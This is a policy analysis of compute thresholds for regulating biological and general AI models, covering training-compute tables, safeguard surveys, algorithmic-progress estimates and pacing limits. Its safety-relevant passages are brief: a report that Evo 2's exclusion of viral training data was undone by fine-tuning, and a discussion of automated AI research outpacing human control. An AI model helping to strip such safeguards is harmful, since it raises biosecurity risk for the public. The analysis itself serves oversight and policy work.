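Many biological models learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter of DNA, using genomes from across all forms of life. Researchers can use the model to generate new sequences or to judge existing ones. If the model assigns a much lower probability to a gene with a mutation than to the gene without it, the mutation is more likely to be harmful. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant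 and colleagues apply this to BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations cause breast cancer. Other models predict a protein's shape, or design a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many medicines do.

*Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 of 33 short proteins designed with an EDEN model to kill bacteria did so in the laboratory. These are early candidates, and the team still has to improve their stability and check their toxicity.

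Unlike a chatbot, a biological model that only continues strings of letters cannot decline a request that looks dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of possible safeguards, notes that such models have no representation of a user's intent and concludes that outside controls, such as restricted access and monitoring, have to provide most of the protection.

### Training compute of the leading models

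Developers and Epoch AI have published compute figures for several leading models. The research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a protein model, in May. The compute figure for ESMC comes from *ESMC 6B*, AlphaNeural's copy of the model's documentation.

| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^24 | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein sequences and structures | Under 10^23 | Below | More than 10 times below | More than 100 times below |
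| Evo 1 (2024) | Genomes | 1.26 × 10^22 | 8 times below | 80 times below | 800 times below |
| ESMC 6B (2026) | Proteins | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.4 times above | 4 times below | 40 times below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above | 1.7 times below | 17 times below |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | Just above | 9 times below |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | DNA, mostly from microbes | 1.95 × 10^24 | 20 times above | 2 times above | 5 times below |
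| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | Genomes | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23 times above | 2 times above | 4 times below |

None of these models reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and most biological models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, found reported training compute ranging from 10^17 FLOP, about a day's work for one chip, to about 10^24. It estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost in the high millions of dollars. At the rental price paid by the developers of the image generator Z-Image, the cost would be closer to $2 million. A well-funded laboratory could afford either sum.

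The largest runs may also be growing more slowly than forecasts suggested. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that training compute had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. A later Epoch AI analysis found that growth slowed after about 2021, to 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein and DNA language models and 2.2-fold for more specialised models such as AlphaFold. Even at 3.7-fold a year, a successor to Evo 2 would have passed 10^25 FLOP by the spring of 2026. No model in the table has done so, and EDEN, a year newer than Evo 2, took slightly less compute.

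Anyone can download Evo 2 and ESMC, and running them takes little equipment. At two bytes per parameter, Evo 2's 40 billion parameters need about 80 gigabytes of memory, which one data-centre chip can provide. ESMC's 6 billion parameters need 12 gigabytes, which a consumer graphics card can provide.

Compute is also a weaker guide to a biological model's ability than to a language model's. Epoch AI thinks that data supply and quality limit biological models more than compute does, and probably even more so where misuse is concerned. In a small test of this, Munsamy and colleagues trained pairs of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on a public DNA collection and the other on an equal amount of DNA from their own collection, which has longer stretches. Prediction error fell faster with added compute for the models trained on their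 own collection. They work for or with the company that owns that collection, so they had an interest in the result, but the result fits Epoch AI's view. If this is right, two training runs of the same size can produce models of quite different ability.

### What a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have caught

The 2023 US order, since revoked, is the only rule so far with a separate compute threshold for biology. That threshold applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

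A few months after the order, Epoch AI checked nearly a hundred biological models and found one above the reporting threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. The Chinese company BioMap Research and Tsinghua University had trained it between January and June 2023. An American reporting requirement would probably not have covered this model, because it was Chinese and largely complete before the order was issued. ESM3 crossed the threshold in 2024. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

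If the order had stayed in force, it would also have covered ESMC, and EDEN if the reporting duty extended to its British developer, Basecamp Research. The threshold therefore worked for the largest models, since a regulator would have learned about them before their release and received a manageable number of reports.

A threshold of 10^23 operations would have missed nearly all biological models, including AlphaFold 2 and Evo 1. More than a dozen models in Epoch AI's 2024 survey were within a factor of ten of that threshold, so lowering it to 10^22 would have caught many more, including academic ones. But no compute threshold works well for adapted models. In the 2026 survey, 253 of 1,196 models were fine-tuned from existing models, and 58 of those used ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta that falls below 10^23. A rule that counts only the compute used for fine-tuning would miss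 practically all of the fine-tuned models.

The order's threshold would also have singled out models by size rather than hazard. Evo 2 is the largest model in the table, but its developers deliberately trained it without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants. A smaller model trained on that data could be more worrying, yet its developers would not have had to report it.

### Defining "primarily biological data"

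The word "primarily" leaves a gap for models trained on a mixture of text and sequences. Epoch AI's example is Galactica, a 2022 language model for science that took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included protein and gene databases, but most of it was text, so the lower threshold probably would not have applied.

The gap could be large. Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids, and one token for each, that makes

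(7 × 10^9) × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP on 10 trillion tokens could train on all of them, and they would make up only 14% of its data. If "primarily" means more than half, the biological threshold does not apply to the model, and its training compute is well below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A drafter could close this gap by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences:

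biological compute = 6 × N × D_bio

where N is the number of parameters and D_bio the number of biological tokens. In the example, that is 14% of 10^25, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 14 times the order's threshold and more than the whole of ESM3's training run. The drawback is that large models would cross the line with only a trace of biology in their data. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need just 1%. If the only duty is to file a report, that does little harm, but under a cap it would block general models for no good reason.

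Counting biological compute also settles how to treat models trained in stages. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences developed GPT-4b micro to redesign proteins, as described in OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. OpenAI started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and then trained it further, according to a passage from the announcement quoted in Hacker News' *Accelerating life sciences research*. The later data was mostly protein sequences, so the model is primarily biological if only the last stage is measured, but it may well be primarily text over its whole training history.

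The term "biological sequence data" also needs a definition. It clearly covers strings of DNA, RNA and amino acids, but it is less clear whether it covers three-dimensional structures, laboratory measurements or written descriptions of what a protein does. Tools that design small molecules, one of the two largest groups in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, are trained mainly on chemical databases and may fall outside the definition.

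No definition based on training data will cover a general model that can do the same work without specialised training. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. For five different targets, laboratory tests found evidence that proteins designed to attach to them did so. General thresholds are the natural way to cover models this large, but comparable open-weight models usually follow within months. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

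### How common safeguards are

Epoch AI's 2026 survey is the broadest check on what developers of biological models do about misuse. Epoch's staff searched scientific databases for models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to select the relevant papers and extract details, then manually checked the 72 most notable models and every model with a reported safeguard. The final list includes leading general models as well as biological ones.

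| Practice | Share of all 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard against misuse | 3.2% |
| A risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| A test for dangerous abilities before release | 2.3% |
| Weights open to download | 23% |
| Access only through the developer's programming interface | 3.8% |

Most of the safeguards are in general models. In the survey, 95% of the leading language models had some safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models (about 17 of nearly 1,200). About six of those 17 filtered their training data, and only one screened requests or outputs during use.

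These figures measure how rarely developers document precautions, not how many models are dangerous. A model that predicts how well a drug candidate dissolves needs no biosecurity safeguard, so the share of models with safeguards should be well below 100%, though nobody has established the right figure. The survey also didn't test whether the safeguards work. It missed papers that staff would have had to buy individually, and it has little information on models that drug companies keep private.

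A drafter will find it harder to classify a dangerous biological capability than a hacking skill, because researchers have good reasons not to publish detailed tests of it. Epoch AI withheld the safeguard entries from its public database and shares them only with people who have a legitimate interest. Protein structure prediction and the design of proteins that attach to a target are clearly *out*, since Biohub offers both for download. Specialists with access to unpublished results would have to judge whether any downloadable model would materially help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

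### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Turning a computer design into a biological product also takes skill with living material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether AI can supply that skill. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with help from language models or with the internet alone, and had them attempt ordinary biology tasks in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

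That result is reassuring, but only nine people across both groups completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

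The trial also provides little evidence about biological models. It tested general language models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and the participants did not use specialised design tools. Someone with a biology degree would be more likely to use those tools, and might gain either more or less from them.

### The alarmed and the sceptical readings

People who are alarmed worry about general and specialised models being used together. A language model can find a biological tool, install it and interpret its output, so users no longer need to be experts in running it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supports part of this argument. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the OpenAI model with the external filters switched off. The model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein design workflows, and it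 beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. On this view, a low compute threshold comes too late, because the tools are already public and the general models that operate them keep improving.

Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that any of this produces a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Many of the tests measure knowledge, and strong models soon score close to the maximum. Hong and colleagues found that models that did well on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work. Sceptics can add that biological models still depend on scarce data, and that most serve purposes with no obvious connection to harm.

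The available evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In the same review, Epoch AI found the risk plausible and thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its precautions before it had proof. SecureBio measured what a model can do on a computer, while Hong and colleagues measured what beginners can do in a laboratory, so their results don't contradict each other. A plausible risk is enough to defend a reporting requirement for large biological models, if the requirement is a small burden. Forbidding the models would need stronger evidence, because a ban would immediately harm medicine.

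### Withholding hazardous training data

If data limits what these models can do, developers can restrict the training data instead of the compute. In the best-documented attempt, Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. They then checked whether this had the intended effect.

One check used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter. For DNA, a perplexity of 1 means certainty and 4 means random guessing among the four letters. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. The team also compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect human virus proteins with laboratory measurements and found no correlation. The model predicted these effects well for bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to get it to produce proteins from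 human viruses, the output was effectively random.

The exclusion therefore worked in the model as released and left its other abilities largely intact. However, it also means that Evo 2 doesn't help someone developing a vaccine against one of those viruses.

The exclusion's main weakness is that Evo 2's weights are public. Brixi and colleagues warned that later training on a specific task might undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert with an AI coding assistant has since done so in a weekend. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, thinks the risk from Evo 2 most likely remains low because other public models already outperform it. This does not show that the method works, since excluding data from one model achieves little if other developers publish models without doing the same, and the exclusion lasts only while the missing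 data is hard to obtain.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes to control the data itself. The most hazardous data would stay in trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved scientists can use data but not remove it. These systems would have no inbound internet connection, and staff would check results for dangerous sequences or instructions before they left. Data would be assigned biosecurity levels, with stricter measures for more hazardous data.

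Such environments already exist for other sensitive data, but nobody has used them for large AI training runs, which might require special computing clusters. A harder problem is that a model trained inside one may still contain hazardous knowledge in its weights when it is released, so the checks would have to cover the model as well as its outputs. The approach also can't withdraw data that is already public. It works best for new measurements, particularly those that link a sequence to what it does, because these are slow and expensive to collect and too scarce for training models. For models and data already in circulation, the remaining controls apply later, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

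## Projecting how fast the computing power needed for a capability falls

Better methods keep lowering the compute that a capability needs, so a threshold that covers it today may no longer cover it in a few years. How soon this happens depends mainly on the speed of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that speed differ more than tenfold.

### Two trends and a formula

Algorithmic progress lowers the number of operations a capability requires, and cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation. Legal thresholds are set in operations, so only algorithmic progress can bring a capability below a threshold. Hardware prices affect who can afford the training run.

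If methods improve by a factor g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

and the time it takes for the requirement to fall by a factor F is

t = log F ÷ log g

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and g = 3, it needs 3.3 × 10^25 a year later. It falls below the European threshold of 10^25 after 2.1 years, early in 2029, and below 10^24 after 4.2 years, early in 2031. Reaching those two levels takes 3.3 and 6.6 years with g = 2, and one and two years with g = 10.

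*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that hardware provides about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, which matches the doubling every two and a half years that Belrose assumed in 2023. If the computation needed for a fixed capability also falls 3-fold a year (g = 3), the cost of reaching it falls 3.9-fold a year. At the rental price that the developers of the image generator Z-Image paid, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million. After 4.2 years the same capability would need 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2 million at today's prices and roughly $700,000 if hardware kept improving at this rate.

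*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall. Computation per dollar doubled about every two years, which lowered the cost by a factor of 4. Better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, which lowered it by a further factor of about 40. Together these trends imply a 160-fold fall, close to the reported one, with most of it due to better methods.

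### Current estimates of the yearly gain

For some time the standard value of g was 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6. Ho and colleagues' figure covers only pre-training, not the reasoning training that has mattered so much since.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines model capabilities with training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is about 6, though results for different model families range from 1 to 50. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

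The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have proposed an international limit on training, has published a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on a general index of ability, the author took the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Given other evidence, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

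A critic commenting on the full post called the method unreliable because the lines for different scores gave yearly falls ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models use less computing power in training by using more on each answer. But the critic forecast a 13-fold fall for one score over the following year, and so disagreed more with the method than with the rate.

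Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, reviews most of these studies and settles on a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The writer adds that this guess might change from day to day. One check compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much training compute. The OpenAI open-weight model scored far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

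The two most recent estimates are lower, partly because they measure something narrower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into one of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is about the cost of running models. That paper tracks the falling prices of open-weight models, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and divides out the part due to cheaper hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and measured a gain of 1.57 a year.

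| Source | Yearly gain g | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small pre-training runs | 1.57 | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
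| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 20 | 9 months | 1.5 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's author asks how fast others catch up with a capability that somebody has already demonstrated, when they can use published methods and distillation. Developing a capability for the first time depends on new ideas. A drafter should therefore use a high value, perhaps 10 or 20, for a capability that a closed model already has, and a lower one for a capability that no model has reached. In both cases it is worth rerunning the projection with values three times higher and three times lower, because a rule that makes sense for only one of the three values depends on a guess.

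### Whether small developers get the same gain

These figures are averages, and a small developer may gain less. Some improvements multiply efficiency by the same factor whatever the size of the run, but others help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of the second kind, a method that makes training twice as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10^25.

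Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most past progress came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. They trained small language models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and removed well-known improvements to see how much more compute the models needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The large exception was the move from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

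The team then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large run in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | About 3,360× | |

For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms over the same decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years. On this account, a university group working at that scale has benefited more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

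The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI objects that it spans about five orders of magnitude. It also objects that the experiments leave out reasoning training and take the effect of better data from other studies. Gundlach and colleagues concede that LSTMs might have done better with better tuning, since few people have tried to scale them up.

Better data may even favour small developers. In Patel and Han's experiments, which went up to 10^19 FLOP, newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large models can tolerate almost any text. The datasets they used are also public. They think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, which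 doesn't help a small developer.

Dependence on scale holds back hobbyists and universities much more than it does a well-funded company just below a legal threshold. These experiments used between 10^13 and 10^19 FLOP, whereas a company keeping just under the European threshold can use almost 10^25. If the gain from Forethought's imaginary method grows evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, it is still about 540× at 10^24, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would get more than half the leader's gain. Dependence on scale also means that the formula, which keeps g constant, probably overstates the speed of long falls, because the best methods help less as the run shrinks.

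### Who benefits from rising efficiency

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency, which comes from both better methods and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less spending to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys better performance, which helps the largest spenders as much as anyone else.

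Suppose one developer spends $200 million on a run and another spends $2 million, and efficiency per dollar rises 3.9-fold a year. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's present level in about 3.4 years. By then, the larger developer's $200 million buys a model that would cost $20 billion today, still a hundred times what the smaller developer's budget buys. In practice, the leaders also raise their budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest runs at about fivefold a year.

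Critics of training limits can cite the access effect, by which a capability that only a few laboratories can afford today becomes affordable to hundreds of companies, until eventually anyone can train a model that has it without exceeding the limit. Defenders can cite the performance effect. If a dangerous capability requires the best available performance, it appears first in the models of the largest spenders, who are few and well known, so a regulator who watches them can learn about it before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that period to prepare defences.

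This is a better argument for a reporting threshold than for a cap. Under a cap, developers below the limit can use cheaper hardware for larger runs but the leaders cannot, so the gap between them narrows. The leaders' only remaining advantage is their private data and methods. A cap therefore slows progress at the frontier but gives defenders less early warning.

The performance effect also doesn't hold for every capability. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. The leaders have little left to gain there, so everyone else catches up. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. The gap between their scores eventually shrinks to zero on any measure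 with an upper limit. If the measure has no limit, the gap lasts unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Whether a skill has a performance ceiling depends on what people want from it. In the paper's example, one software engineer checks an AI's code every few hours and cares about its success rate. Because that rate cannot exceed 100%, cheap models will eventually be as good as expensive ones for this engineer. Another engineer wants to hand over the longest possible job. Since there is no limit to how long a job can be, cheap models will never be as good as expensive ones for that purpose.

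Voice cloning has an upper limit of this kind, and small developers have largely reached it. In hacking, a lead over the other side stays valuable, so the performance effect is much more useful to a regulator there.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

Since budgets are rising along with efficiency, more models cross any fixed threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the 90% interval is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81.

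Their method works down from the world's supply of computing power:

1. They project the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3.
2. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
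4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90%.
5. They fill each size group with randomly drawn models until its share runs out, and repeat the whole simulation a thousand times.

When the method was applied to 2020–2023, every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This is a fairly easy test, because the proportions were set using the same years. The data also cover only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But the forecast includes Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe, and the AI Act would not apply to those.

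The evidence so far fits the forecast, but it is thin. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models above 10^25 FLOP. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22. For the end of 2026, the median is 77, with a range of 51 to 119. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so it gives only a minimum for comparison, but warnings in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass the European threshold are consistent with the forecast. For models above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24. A separate projection by Epoch AI gives about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

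### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator has reason to raise a fixed compute threshold because the number of models above it keeps growing and many of them are far behind the frontier. But models below the threshold also become more capable every year, which is a reason to lower it.

Kumar and Manning examine an alternative, a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. For a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computing power, they project a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with yearly intervals from 6 to 35. The regulator's workload would stay roughly constant, and the rule would keep covering the models most likely to show new capabilities.

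But a relative threshold rises with the frontier, so the computing power needed for older capabilities falls further below it. Suppose the largest run this year takes 10^27 FLOP and that figure grows fivefold a year. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. With g = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would by then take 1.1 × 10^25, less than 1/200 of the threshold.

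To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by g every year. With g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after four years. Training Z-Image took more compute than that, so the rule would by then cover ordinary image generators. With g = 10, the threshold would fall that far in about two years.

A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to see new capabilities early and accepts that older ones will spread. If the regulator wants to keep a known capability out of circulation, a falling threshold is a better fit, but it covers more developers, including smaller ones, each year. A relative threshold also makes little sense as a cap, because it would stop moving once the cap stopped the largest run from growing.

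### Whether a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress

All these projections assume that research continues as before. A cap might slow it, because researchers need compute to discover and test new methods. If a cap lowers g, the compute needed for a capability will take longer to fall below the cap.

Gundlach and colleagues think the effect could be large. If most gains appear only as runs grow, stopping that growth would stop most of them, and researchers would also lose the chance to notice methods that look unremarkable in small tests. In the extreme case, only improvements that work at any scale would continue. Those improvements cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 1.09 a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 26 years. This is too slow to use as a forecast because it leaves out better data, reasoning training and distillation.

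A University of Chicago team reached a similar conclusion by reviewing the literature and running small tests. One member explains in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Researchers might adapt to a cap, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model in which capabilities stall once compute stops growing, but it adds that researchers facing a lasting compute shortage might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap on training runs would do little to stop that kind of progress.

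The most direct attempt to measure the effect produced two incompatible estimates. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace research compute with researchers, a measure economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is near zero, extra researchers can't make up for missing compute, and if it is well above one, they largely can. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted only experiments close in size to the largest models. Even the lower estimate doesn't show that a cap would stop progress, because a cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Laboratories could use their spare chips for many more experiments at the permitted size.

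AI systems that do research themselves could raise g, and a cap on training would not stop anyone from running existing systems. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. A cap would create those shortages, so the result may not hold under one.

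Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues in *The Closing Window* that algorithms improve so fast that a limit meant to last more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research too. Without them, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller groups of chips, and the approach would fail once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 30% of its rated speed performs between 1.6 × 10^21 and 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, depending on arithmetic precision. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that level in nine or ten years with g = 3, or in just under five with g = 10, if the trend held that long and the model fitted in the card's memory.

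Research restrictions would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers and notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and rules for human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

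## Judging what a training limit still delays and what the delay is worth

As methods improve, the amount of training needed to reproduce a demonstrated capability eventually falls below any fixed limit. A training limit is better suited to delaying capabilities that nobody has developed yet, because there are no weights to download or outputs to copy. Most defenders of training limits have these undeveloped capabilities in mind.

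### How a limit can hold back what does not yet exist

The case for limits rests on the observations that new capabilities usually appear first in the largest training runs and that later developers depend heavily on earlier ones.

Hacking in 2026 fits the first observation. The two models behind the largest jumps that AISI had measured, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both came from leading American laboratories, and the open-weight models that AISI tested in July were still four to seven months behind the closed frontier. But a limit on the size of training runs holds back a new capability only if the capability needs a larger run, and some do not. OpenAI's o1 reasoned far better than GPT-4o after further training that probably added less than a tenth to the compute already used, so a cap slightly above the size of GPT-4o's training run would not have stopped it.

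Later developers train their models on answers from the leader's models, read the leader's papers and know that the goal is reachable. This help may partly explain why the compute needed to catch up with an existing model falls tenfold in only nine months at MIRI's rate, while the same fall takes about two years at the threefold-a-year rate for pre-training. If a limit stops the leaders, their followers lose some of this help, including those in countries that never agreed to the limit.

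An untrained model also can't leak. Once a closed model is trained, thieves can steal its weights or its developer can publish them by mistake.

The effect on timing is easiest to see with two dates:

date anyone can download it = date the first developer has it + open–closed lag

Withholding a finished model can at best lengthen the lag. A training limit moves the first date. Suppose that a leading laboratory would develop some capability in January 2027 and that an open-weight model would match it six months later. A six-month limit then has these effects:

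| | First developer has it | Anyone can download it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | January 2027 | July 2027 | 6 months |
| Limit that holds everyone back equally | July 2027 | January 2028 | 6 months |
| Limit on the leader only, with a follower who needs no help from it | July 2027 | July 2027 | None |

The middle row is the best case for a limit, because in practice followers who are still below the permitted size can use the six months to catch up. In the last row, the limit doesn't delay public access, and it removes the period in which only a known company had the capability. If the follower does depend on the leader's outputs, the public date falls between July 2027 and January 2028.

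### Automated AI research

The strongest case for a limit concerns the automation of AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need. They did not ask for an immediate limit.

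Restricting access to a finished model does little about this danger. The developer is the main user of a model that does AI research, so the model can speed up work on its successors even without outside customers. The remaining options are to delay training the model, or to train it but not use it for research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suspect that a limit on new base models may come too late. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development slowed. They find it plausible that further training of existing pre-trained models would be enough to produce a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that matches the best human researchers and fully automates their work. Such a system could then most likely build smarter ones despite the limit. They add that nobody knows how much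 this depends on better base models.

The evidence on reasoning training doesn't settle how much a training limit still delays. Cursor got large gains from an existing base model, but it also found that better pre-training still helps. The delay also depends on the type of limit. Larsen and colleagues assessed a proposed limit on how well a base model predicts text, which would leave all later training unrestricted. A cap on total training compute would be stricter, because legal totals include reasoning training by the same developer. Under such a cap, Composer 2.5 would count at nearly seven times the compute of its base model.

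If they are right, a limit adopted now would delay automated research only by the extra time it takes to get there using existing base models. They still support the proposal as one part of a slowdown that would eventually have to restrict other things too.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

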